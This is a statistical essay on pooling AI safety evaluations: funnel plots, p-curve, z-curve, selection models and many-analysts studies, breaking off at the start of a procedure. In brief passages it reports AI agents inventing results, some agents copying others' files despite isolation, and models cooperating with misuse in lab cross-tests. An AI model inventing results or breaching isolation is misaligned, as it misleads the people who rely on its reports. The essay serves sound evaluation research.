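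Some kinds of selection leave the plot symmetrical. If teams rerun a test until the result is within one standard error of a published figure, they cut off both sides of the funnel equally. When the published figure is correct, b₁ stays near zero and trim-and-fill has no gap to fill. But the points occupy only the inner half of the triangle. With 12 honest evaluations of the same true rate, that would happen only 1 or 2% of the time, so the funnel's width can reveal a problem that a symmetry test would miss.

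### Why the plot misleads for harm rates

Egger's test assumes that a study's standard error is unrelated to chance errors in its result, but this is false for a proportion because both are calculated from the same count. The standard error of the log-odds is √(1/a + 1/(n − a)) for *a* harmful outputs in *n* cases. With 100 cases, the standard error is √(1/2 + 1/98), or 0.71, at a rate of 2% and √(1/10 + 1/90), or 0.33, at a rate of 10%. The evaluation with the lower rate looks less than half as precise, although both tested the same number of cases.

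Suppose ten teams each test 100 fresh prompts on a system with a true harm rate of 5%. They find 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 harmful outputs, and all publish. The variation is ordinary sampling error, but Egger's regression on the log-odds scale gives a slope of −4.4, with a p-value below one in a million. The points lie along a curve because, with *n* fixed at 100, the count determines both the log odds and their standard error.

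The direction of the lean depends on the scale:

| Scale | SE at 2% | SE at 10% | Position of the low rates | Results that seem to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.71 | 0.33 | Bottom | Imprecise evaluations with high rates |
| Percentages | 1.4 points | 3.0 points | Top | Imprecise evaluations with low rates |
| Arcsine | 0.05 | 0.05 | Same level as the high rates | None |

A reviewer might accuse developers of hiding high harm rates if the results are plotted as log-odds, but suspect that someone hid low ones if the same results are plotted as percentages. The pattern reverses for attack success rates above 50%, since 98% has the same standard error as 2%. On the log-odds scale, a set of very successful attacks would therefore seem to be missing low success rates. This false signal would look especially convincing because attack researchers do have a reason to leave out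 low rates.

*In meta-analyses of proportion studies, funnel plots* (Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations in which the usual plot of log-odds against precision was asymmetrical when the proportions were extreme, even though no study was missing. Plots of log-odds against the number of participants showed no asymmetry. Hunter and colleagues found the same weakness in the usual plot with real data on deaths after surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms, and they suggest plotting log-odds against study size.

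This fixes the arithmetic, but a reviewer still needs to know which results people would want to hide. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends against both funnel plots and Egger's test for proportions, partly because there is no agreed definition of a "positive" proportion. For harm rates, what counts as positive depends on who ran the evaluation. A plot that mixes attack papers with developers' reports could look symmetrical even if both groups had left out many unfavorable results.

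Reviews of proportions still use these tests. *Global Prevalence of Alloimmunization in Adults with Sickle Cell Disease* plots prevalence against its standard error and runs Egger's test. *The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis* notes that funnel plots can be inaccurate for extreme proportions and uses a Doi plot instead, but it also runs Egger's test.

Plotting the number of cases is also of limited use in AI safety because many evaluations take their size from a fixed benchmark. If ten teams each send all 400 HarmBench requests once, the ten points lie on a horizontal line, and no funnel can form. Sterne and colleagues advise against asymmetry tests in this situation. Even when prompt sets range from 100 to 500, as is usual in jailbreak research, precision varies by a factor of only about 2.2 at a given harm rate. In the example with nine configurations,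 if every team had used 100 prompts, each published rate would be about 7 percentage points too high and the plot would show no asymmetry.

The link between study size and selective reporting may also be weaker for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. A large clinical trial is hard to hide because hundreds of people know about it, but a developer can run 10,000 prompts overnight and tell nobody. Large evaluations may therefore be no less prone to selective reporting than small ones.

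### Two tests that disagree about persuasion

Funnel plots are more reliable when each study compares two groups. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared messages from language models with messages from people, with 12 effect sizes and 17,422 participants in total. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small-sample correction.

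The pooled g was 0.02 (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093), so on average neither side was clearly more persuasive. I² was 76%. The interval implies a τ of about 0.1, so the effect in a new comparison could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25.

Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.018, which indicates funnel plot asymmetry. Trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low and attribute the Egger result to the small number of studies and their heterogeneity. They point to one small experiment with an unusually large effect, in which the model adapted its arguments to each participant.

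The reviewers' explanation is plausible. If personalization makes a model more persuasive, and the one experiment that used it happened to be small, the funnel plot would be asymmetric even without publication bias. But trim-and-fill adding no effect sizes isn't strong support for a low risk of bias. The reviewers excluded four of the 11 studies that met the other criteria because they couldn't obtain the necessary statistics, even after writing to the researchers. If those four had results similar to the rest, their absence would leave no gap in the plot, and trim-and-fill would still add nothing. With only 12 effect sizes, several of them from the same study, neither test provides much evidence about publication bias.

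### The shape of significant p-values

A p-curve can use studies of any size. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed it in *P-Curve* (2014) to test whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of significant findings. It uses only p-values below 0.05 because, they reasoned, researchers often leave nonsignificant results unpublished but could publish any significant one.

If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely. A p-value below 0.01 occurs 1% of the time, and so does one between 0.04 and 0.05, so the p-curve is flat. If there is a true effect, very low p-values are more common, so the curve is right-skewed and peaks near zero. The skew depends on statistical power, the chance that a study of a real effect gets a significant result. In one published example, studies with 46% power produce about six p-values below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05. At 79% power,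 the ratio is about 18.

The third shape, a left-skewed curve, comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. Researchers who do this probably stop once they get below 0.05, so their p-values pile up just under it. Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on 20 psychology experiments that reported results only after adjusting for another variable. They took this as a hint that the simpler analysis had not been significant. The p-curve for these experiments was left-skewed, while the curve for 20 experiments without such hints was right-skewed.

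To test for right skew, we first divide each p-value by 0.05. The result is the chance of a p-value at least that low among significant results when there is no effect. For five studies with p-values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.008, 0.015 and 0.032, this gives 0.02, 0.06, 0.16, 0.30 and 0.64. The 2014 version of the test combines them with Fisher's method:

−2 × (ln 0.02 + ln 0.06 + ln 0.16 + ln 0.30 + ln 0.64) = 20.4

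If none of the studies had a true effect, this number would follow a chi-square distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, two for each p-value. It would be at least 20.4 about 2.6% of the time, so selective reporting of significant results is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In 2015, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson switched to Stouffer's method, which converts each of the five numbers to a position on the normal curve, adds the positions and divides by √5. The table applies both methods to this set and two others:

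| Five p-values | Fisher's method | Stouffer's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.008, 0.015, 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.008, 0.015, 0.0499 | 0.034 | 0.16 |
| 0.022, 0.031, 0.038, 0.044, 0.048 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The last set is what p-hacking might produce, and neither method finds right skew in it. The middle set differs from the first only in its highest p-value, but that change makes the result non-significant under Stouffer's method.

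### Which safety results have a p-curve

A harm rate on its own has no p-value because a p-value comes from testing a hypothesis. If a model answered 12% of requests harmfully, that result is neither significant nor nonsignificant until someone compares it with another rate. Reviewers therefore can't apply p-curve to most of the harm rates they pool.

A reviewer could apply a p-curve to comparisons, such as a model with and without a defense. If the model answers 40 of 200 prompts harmfully without the defense and 24 of 200 different prompts with it, the standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of 0.029. The reviewer could collect one such p-value from each paper that proposes a defense. No published review of AI safety evaluations appears to have done this.

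A p-curve requires independent p-values. A paper that tests one defense against ten attacks often uses the same prompts, model and judge for all of them, so its ten p-values are closely related. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend taking one result per finding by a fixed rule, such as the first one reported, and then checking whether using the last one instead changes the conclusion. They also ask reviewers to set the rule for including studies in advance and to publish it.

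The p-values must also be evenly distributed when there is no effect. Counts of harmful outputs are whole numbers, so only certain p-values can occur. When the gaps between those values are large, as they can be with well-defended models, dividing by 0.05 is inaccurate.

P-curve can also miss the kind of selection that is most common in jailbreak research. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, cite earlier work by Ulrich and Miller on researchers who run several tests and report the one with the lowest p-value. Suppose a team runs independent tests comparing nine useless configurations with a baseline, and reports only the lowest p-value. It will be below 0.05 about 37% of the time. Of those significant results, 23% will be below 0.01 and 17% between 0.04 and 0.05. The curve is slightly right-skewed even though none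 of the configurations works, and with enough such papers the test would find "evidential value".

Even a correct p-curve result addresses only selective reporting, not whether the judge was right. If a defense makes a model write gibberish and the judge counts gibberish as safe, the measured harm rate really does fall, and the p-values will be low. Simonsohn and colleagues note more generally that flawed studies can have evidential value because of their flaws.

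### The dispute over p-curve

Morey and Davis-Stober argue that researchers should stop using the p-curve tests. They reviewed 186 papers that cite the 2015 version and found that 84% of the p-curves were significantly right-skewed. But most of their criticism concerns the mathematics of the tests.

One problem, visible in the table, is that with Stouffer's method a p-value close enough to 0.05 can cancel any amount of evidence from the other studies. In one example, three studies have z-statistics (a result divided by its standard error) of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, and the combined p-value is 0.048. Rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198.

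The cut-off also means that stronger evidence can weaken the conclusion. Suppose the weakest study in the middle set of five p-values had a p-value of 0.051. It would be excluded, and the other four would give a combined p-value of 0.005 with Stouffer's method. With its actual p-value of 0.0499, the study is included and the combined p-value rises to 0.16.

Morey and Davis-Stober also prove that the Stouffer version is inadmissible for common test statistics, meaning that another test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some. They object to the phrase "evidential value" because users often treat a significant result as a sign that a whole literature is sound, when it implies only that at least one study has a true effect.

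Their last criticism is of the p-curve app's estimate of the average power of a set of studies. When power varies between studies, this estimate can be wrong however many studies there are. In their example, the true average is 66%, but the estimate approaches 87% as studies are added. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) describes a real case, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. P-curve predicted that 91% of the replications would succeed, but 36% did. The blog belongs to Ulrich Schimmack, a developer of a competing method.

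Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, agrees, "leaving aside some nuance", that p-curve can have all four properties the critics object to, but disputes that they matter in realistic cases. He simulated sets of about ten studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001. The combined evidence became weaker in only 0.2% to 2.8% of the simulations. Adding a p-value of 0.04988 to each set reduced the test's power by at most 5 percentage points, and a study with 35% power would get a p-value that close to 0.05 only about once in 2,500 tries. The p-curve app also shows how the result changes when the user drops the highest p-values, which would reveal the influence of such a value.

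Simonsohn defends Stouffer's method as a deliberate choice. Five p-values of 0.01 give a combined p-value of 0.03 with Stouffer's method and 0.097 with Fisher's. One p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 give 0.68 with Stouffer's and 0.012 with Fisher's. Simonsohn would rather trust several moderately strong results than a single extreme one, which may come from a mistake or fraud. He also argues that the bias in the power estimate comes from a few studies with extremely high power, and that ordinary variation causes little of it.

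Simonsohn's simulations are good evidence that the edge cases are rare when studies have moderate power, but comparisons of AI systems may not have moderate power. Some defenses cut the harm rate from 80% to 5%, which gives nearly 100% power with a few hundred prompts, while others barely work. Simonsohn himself says the power estimate fails under these conditions, so safety reviewers should avoid it.

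The case against Fisher's version is weaker. Morey and Davis-Stober suggest avoiding it for now because its properties are uncertain for t-tests and for mixtures of different tests. But they also show that it is admissible for chi-square statistics with one degree of freedom, and comparing two independent harm rates produces such a statistic when the counts are large. A reviewer with a set of these comparisons could reasonably use Fisher's version and report the result with and without the most extreme p-values.

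### Selection models

A selection model explicitly accounts for missing results. It combines a model of the true effects, usually the varying-rate model, with a function that gives the probability of publication for each possible result. In a simple version, researchers publish every significant result and a fraction π of the others. The analyst estimates π together with the average effect and τ by fitting the model to the published results.

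The estimates depend on the model's assumptions about both the true effects and the chance of publication. Most models assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution. If they really fall into separate groups, such as defenses that work and defenses that don't, the model may treat the natural gap between the groups as a sign of missing studies. A model in which the chance of publication jumps at p = 0.05 can also give wrong estimates if that chance actually rises gradually.

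*Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) notes that most selection models also need many studies for reliable estimates, and recommends sensitivity analysis for small meta-analyses. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes several strengths of selection instead of estimating it, and reports how the pooled result changes.

Sensitivity analysis also works for bare harm rates, provided that the reviewer replaces significance with a harm rate that evaluators might want to hide. Suppose ten developers publish evaluations of similar systems. Eight report rates below 10%, with an average of 5%, and two report higher rates, with an average of 20%. The plain average is 8%. If developers publish only half of their results above 10%, there should be four such evaluations instead of two, and the average becomes

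(8 × 5% + 4 × 20%) / 12 = 10%

If they publish only a quarter, it becomes 12.5%. A reader can't tell from the ten results which figure is right, but can see how much selection it would take to change the conclusion. The calculation assumes that the unpublished high rates resemble the published ones, but the unpublished rates could well be higher.

### Z-curve

Bartoš and Schimmack developed the current version of z-curve in *Z-curve 2.0* (2022). Like p-curve, it uses only significant results, but it allows power to vary. It treats the z-statistics as a mixture of seven normal distributions with whole-number means from 0 to 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution with a mean of 0 represents tests of effects that don't exist.

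The method finds the mixture that best fits the z-statistics above 1.96 and extends it below 1.96 to estimate how many nonsignificant results there should be. This gives the expected discovery rate, the share of all tests researchers ran that should have been significant. If the share of published results that are significant is much higher, some nonsignificant results are probably missing. In a simulated example in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), the two shares differed by 13 percentage points.

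Extending the curve into a region without data is difficult. *Concerns about the z-curve method* (Erik van Zwet, 2026) simulated sets of 100 studies in which a quarter tested nonexistent effects and the rest had an average z-statistic of 4. Only about one of the roughly 75 significant results in each set would come from a nonexistent effect. Z-curve missed the group of nonexistent effects entirely in 40 of 100 simulations. Its 95% intervals for the expected discovery rate contained the true value only 65% of the time. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) also finds that the bootstrap, the resampling method z-curve uses for its intervals, can fail to produce intervals that contain the true value as often as stated.

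Bartoš broadly accepted the simulation. He replied that coverage comes close to 95% with 1,000 studies and that he had intended the method for large surveys of research. Schimmack called the scenario unrealistic, because in most literatures z-statistics become rarer the further they are above the cut-off. He thinks z-curve works with as few as 50 significant results.

High heterogeneity can weaken z-curve even though the method allows for it. According to *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, z-statistics from high-powered studies spread over a wide range and leave little evidence near 1.96 about what is missing below it. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) proposes checking the fit by drawing the fitted distribution over the observed one, because a statistical test may show that one model fits better than another even when neither fits well.

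Van Zwet's scenario may be rare in psychology but is quite plausible for AI defenses, where some do nothing and others produce large effects in tests of several hundred prompts. A reviewer would also struggle to find 50 independent significant comparisons of the same defense. Reaching 50 would mean combining many defenses, models and attacks, and the result would describe how selectively researchers report defenses in general, without correcting the harm rate of any particular system.

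## What many-analysts studies show about expected disagreement

To test for excess agreement among evaluations that use different methods, a reviewer needs to know how much disagreement those methods should cause. Researchers in other fields have measured this with many-analysts studies, in which independent teams receive the same data and the same question. Because the teams share one sample, identical analyses would give identical answers, and Q would be zero instead of k − 1. Any spread in the answers comes from the teams' own choices.

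### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio between the two groups, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread, and teams whose work their peers rated more highly did not agree more closely.

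In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans. The scans came from 108 people who had made risky decisions in the scanner, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task. No two teams used the same workflow, and their results varied considerably.

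A reviewer can't pool the answers from a many-analysts study in the ordinary way because they all come from the same data, as *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out. If 70 teams analyzed one sample identically and a reviewer treated their results as 70 independent studies, the reported standard error would be too small by a factor of about eight (√70).

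In the largest of the three studies, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team first reproduced an earlier study's results and then submitted a plan before running its own analysis. The organizers promised coauthorship to every team that finished, whatever it found, so no team needed a striking result to earn it.

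The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Just over half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each of two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

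Breznau and colleagues recorded 166 decisions by the teams and used the 107 most common to try to explain the spread in estimates. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance, the researchers' own characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. A reviewer may therefore be unable to account for disagreement by listing each team's methods. Harm rates may be easier to explain, though, because changing a single recorded choice has shifted them by tens of points in experiments.

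Researchers in some fields have found that experience does matter. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of another brain-imaging technique, lists it in its title as one of the factors that affect reproducibility.

### One hundred published studies

Organizers of many-analysts studies may have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They picked one claim from each and recruited 457 researchers, who carried out 504 reanalyses of the original data.

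To compare results, Aczel and colleagues converted them where possible to Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original *d*, and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions were more consistent, as reanalysts agreed with the original claim in 74% of cases, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. Analysts didn't agree more closely when samples were larger.

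All the reanalysts confirmed the claim in 34 of the 100 studies. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of confirming the claim, five out of five would do so only about 22% of the time. Some claims must therefore be much more robust than others, so the average level of disagreement is a poor guide to any one of them. Nearly half of the experimental claims held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones.

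The true spread could be wider. The reanalysts had the published paper, which may have drawn them toward its methods, and Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose results they couldn't reproduce. But some reanalysts may have tried to find a different answer.

A safety evaluation is more like an experiment than an observational study, because the evaluator chooses the prompts and doesn't have to adjust for confounding variables. Its results should therefore depend less on the choice of statistical analysis. However, the analysts of the 100 studies worked with data that had already been collected, while safety teams also differ in what data they collect.

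### Did the teams answer the same question?

The main objection to these projects is that the teams disagreed because the question was vague. Sociologists who reread the soccer teams' reports found at least four versions of the question. Some teams estimated the simple difference in red cards between darker and lighter players. Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, so they tried to control for other factors, such as a player's position. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few tried unusual methods to widen the range of findings.

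The sociologists then settled on the discrimination question and ran 486 regressions, covering every combination of control variables and model forms they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams. Regressions generated by computer from two researchers' assumptions may vary less than real teams' results do. But among the ten original teams that had clearly asked the discrimination question, the standard deviation was still only 0.10.

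The drop from 0.45 to 0.10 exaggerates the benefit of a clear question, because two teams with odds ratios near 2.9 account for most of the variance behind the 0.45. Without them the figure would be closer to 0.2, so a clear question still seems to have removed much of the disagreement.

All 486 odds ratios were above 1, but this agreement didn't make the answer right, because none of the regressions could adjust for factors missing from the data, such as the exact number of minutes each player spent on the field. The sociologists calculated that a missing factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect nonsignificant, and they thought it fairly likely that such factors exist. The regressions agreed partly because they all lacked the same data, much as evaluations can agree because they share a judge.

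In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) makes a similar objection to the immigration study. The teams had two main measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, so they were testing several hypotheses. Much of the variation was also among estimates from the same team. The 174 estimates in the earlier study that the teams had reproduced cover a similarly broad range.

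In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) say that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variance. They consider that share important because the teams drew conflicting conclusions, and readers usually remember a study's conclusion. They agree that researchers should specify their questions more carefully, but say there isn't yet enough evidence to know how much this would reduce the spread. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) are more optimistic and attribute part of the variability to pitfalls that analysts can avoid.

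Both sides of the exchange have a point. Almost 89% of the variance was within teams, so the range of the 1,253 estimates is a poor measure of how much the teams disagreed. But the split between 54 conclusions against the hypothesis and 23 for it is real disagreement, whatever caused it.

The question "How often does this model give dangerous answers?" is at least as vague as the question about referees. Suppose six teams receive the same 200 saved answers, of which 80 are not refusals, 30 contain specific instructions and 12 contain instructions that would work. Two teams count everything except refusals and report 40%, two count specific instructions and report 15%, and two count working instructions and report 6%. The standard deviation of the six results is about 16 percentage points, even though no team misread an answer. If all six had received the same written definition, most of that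 spread would disappear. Close agreement would therefore be surprising if each team wrote its own definition of harm, but not if they all used the same precise one.

### AI agents as analysts

In 2026, researchers began running many-analysts studies with AI agents, which can write and run their own analysis code. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so their study provides some of the evidence that Breznau and Rinke said was missing. They used the soccer data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows down programmers, and a US election survey.

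Four language models carried out 4,946 analyses. An AI auditor rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. The results of the remaining 3,303 still varied widely, and those based on the election survey differed even in the direction of the effect. A precise estimand evidently doesn't remove all the variation.

But some of this spread was deliberate. Bertran and colleagues gave the agents five sets of instructions, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged them to hunt for a significant result. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two, depending on the dataset. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference. In another test, the agents received the documented method of one human team that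 had analyzed the soccer data, and could depart from it if they saw a reason to. Their estimates clustered around that team's result.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) left more to the agents. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. The table shows four of these features. Its last two columns give the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year.

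| Feature | Most influential choice | All 150 agents | Agents that made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Count dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | Use logarithms or plain values | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
| Volatility | Use logarithms or plain values | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Market efficiency | Which measure, and whether to ignore its sign | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |

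Agents that counted dollars typically found that volume had risen by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. Both findings can be right because share prices rose over the period. "Volume" was ambiguous, as "harm" is, and agents that chose the same meaning hardly disagreed. On market efficiency, however, agents that made the same choice still disagreed about as much as the whole group.

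Gao and Xiao then let the agents read one another's work. After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread stayed almost the same. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those whose measures converged. The agents seem to have converged by imitation. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without strict isolation, some agents had found and copied other agents' files.

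Safety researchers also read one another's papers before designing their own tests, so separate evaluations can end up sharing prompts and judges through imitation.

### How many analysts one model is worth

Running the same model a hundred times gives a hundred separate analyses, but they tend to use the same methods. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 87% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next. All the agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio instead.

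About 69% of the variation in this choice was between the two models. If any two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.69, then by the formula for a panel of judges, any number of runs would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent analysts. This is a rough figure from two models and one choice, but Gao and Xiao found significant differences between the models on all six questions. The runs can still count as independent for someone who only wants to know what Sonnet 4.6 does with these data, but they don't measure how far reasonable analysts in general would disagree.

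A second group of 35 agents, built on OpenAI's models, shows how a shared habit can produce misleading agreement. Of these agents, 34 measured trading volume by counting shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Anyone who saw only these results might have thought the fall in volume was beyond dispute. The quoted spread left less room for interpretation, and the two companies' agents found the same median change, −6.2% a year. That agreement is better evidence because the agents had different habits.

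People may also make choices that no agent makes. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line.

Using models from several companies helps only partly. *Taxi* (2026) examines agents that decide whether a reported software security flaw is real. Two models behaved far more alike on the same report (a similarity of 0.58) than one model did on two reports (0.29). Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts had investigated about as similarly as pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one called the flaw real and the other a false alarm. The models also shared errors, as panels of judges do.

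*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) is more encouraging about using several AI analysts. The study reanalyzed published papers and found 55 results that another choice of method might affect. In 41 of these cases, only one analyst noticed the problem, so a reviewer who relied on a single analyst would have missed many of them. But the problems an analyst notices may not be serious. When a medical expert examined five of one analyst's highest-scored cases, two of the alternative analyses seemed less defensible than the originals, and the other three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

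*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested six models on one task, recommends running an analysis many times. This is a good way to measure how much a model's results vary, but it won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

### Developers and governments testing the same models

The nearest counterparts in AI safety are cases where several organizations test the same models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI said the tests were meant to find undesirable tendencies and were not full-scale threat models.

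Anthropic and OpenAI both used simulated scenarios to look for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and excessive flattery. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned. o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse, such as requests for detailed instructions on making drugs.

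In the exercise, both companies covered the same broad topics, but each chose its own scenarios and grading methods and examined a different set of models. The differences among OpenAI's four models are fairly informative because one company tested them all. A difference between Anthropic's findings about o3 and OpenAI's findings about Claude Opus 4 could come from the models or from the tests. To learn how much the tests matter, both companies would have to report a harm rate for the same model, using the same definition of harm. Outsiders did test each company's models, but they were competitors, who may have their own reasons to find faults.

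Government institutes have held more of the method fixed. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced its first joint exercise, in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to make things up and its abilities in several languages. The second exercise, led by Singapore, was closer to a study of harm rates. Participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts in five categories of harm. A language model and human annotators judged the answers.

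The models and harm categories stayed the same across languages, but the translations and annotators changed. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the language-model judge, compared with people, both varied with the language and the type of harm. A higher harm rate in one language could therefore mean that the model was less safe in it, that the translation had made the requests clearer, or that the judge understood the answers less well. Having people check the judge in every language helps with the last problem. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Its organizers focused more on problems with the testing methods than on the scores.

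### When close agreement is no surprise

If teams with identical data often disagree, teams that also choose their own prompts, judges and thresholds should usually disagree more. Close agreement between their published harm rates then needs an explanation. The most common exception in AI safety is a harm rate near zero.

Zhang's 12 wordings of a judge's instructions gave DeepSeek V3 harm rates with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points around an average of 26%. On the log-odds scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.46. If different methods changed the log-odds of every system by the same amount, the standard deviation in percentage points would be roughly 0.46 × p(1 − p), where p is the harm rate:

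| True harm rate | Spread from methods (points) | Sampling error with 200 cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 26% | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When the true rate is 1%, differences in method affect the results less than sampling error does, so it is not unusual for six evaluations to all find rates between 0% and 2%. The same holds for attacks that succeed 99% of the time. The disagreement may still matter in practice, because a rate of 2% means four times as many harmful answers as a rate of 0.5%. Yet 200 test cases are too few to distinguish those two rates reliably.

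Results can also stay steady for reasons other than a low rate. GPT-4.1's harm rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 points around roughly 4%, which is only about 0.2 in log-odds. Its answers were probably easier to judge than DeepSeek V3's. Different judges may agree closely on systems like this even at higher rates.

Very large effects are another exception, at least for conclusions about direction. Suppose a defense cuts the true harm rate from 80% to 5%. A judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones would show a fall from 67% to 18%. A more lenient judge that catches 50% and wrongly flags 2% would show a fall from 40% to 4%. Both results would indicate that the defense works, and their agreement on that point would be no reason for suspicion. But the measured improvement would be 49 points with the first judge and 36 with the second, so it would be odd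 if the two figures matched to within a point.

Gao and Xiao found a similar contrast between direction and strength of evidence. They had AI agents rerun ten published studies with every combination of choices the agents had judged defensible. In eight of the studies, at least 72% of the new estimates pointed the same way as the original (counting only the first result for the two studies that had two). But in eight of the ten, fewer than half of the estimates both pointed the same way and were statistically significant.

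Evaluations that follow the same protocol should also agree. *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"* (Röver and Friede, 2023) collected 26 pairs of clinical trials with the same entry criteria and treatment. The two results pointed in the same direction in 24 pairs. Four pairs differed significantly, while chance alone would produce one or two, so some real variation may remain even under a shared protocol.

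Röver and Friede also show that two trials provide little information about heterogeneity. Even when the true effects vary with a standard deviation twice each trial's standard error, the usual estimate of heterogeneity from two trials will be zero about 44% of the time. Nearly equal harm rates from two safety evaluations are therefore only weak evidence that their methods agree.

We can't use the soccer and immigration studies to estimate how much safety teams' measurements of a harm rate should differ. The teams in those studies chose statistical models to isolate the effect of one factor among many, whereas a safety team mostly labels answers and counts them.

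## A procedure for combining safety evaluations

Nobody has measured how much harm rates should differ between safety teams, so a reviewer who wants to combine the teams' evaluations has to estimate the expected spread from the evaluations themselves. The procedure below draws on general practice in meta-analysis, for which *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026) gives a recent checklist. It also uses statistical models that government institutes in Britain and the United States recommend for AI evaluations.

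### The steps in order

1. State the estimand in the terms that Chouldechova and colleagues set out: the definition of harm, the population of requests, the attacker's resources and the rule for combining tries. If a paper leaves one out and its authors can't supply it, list its rate separately.

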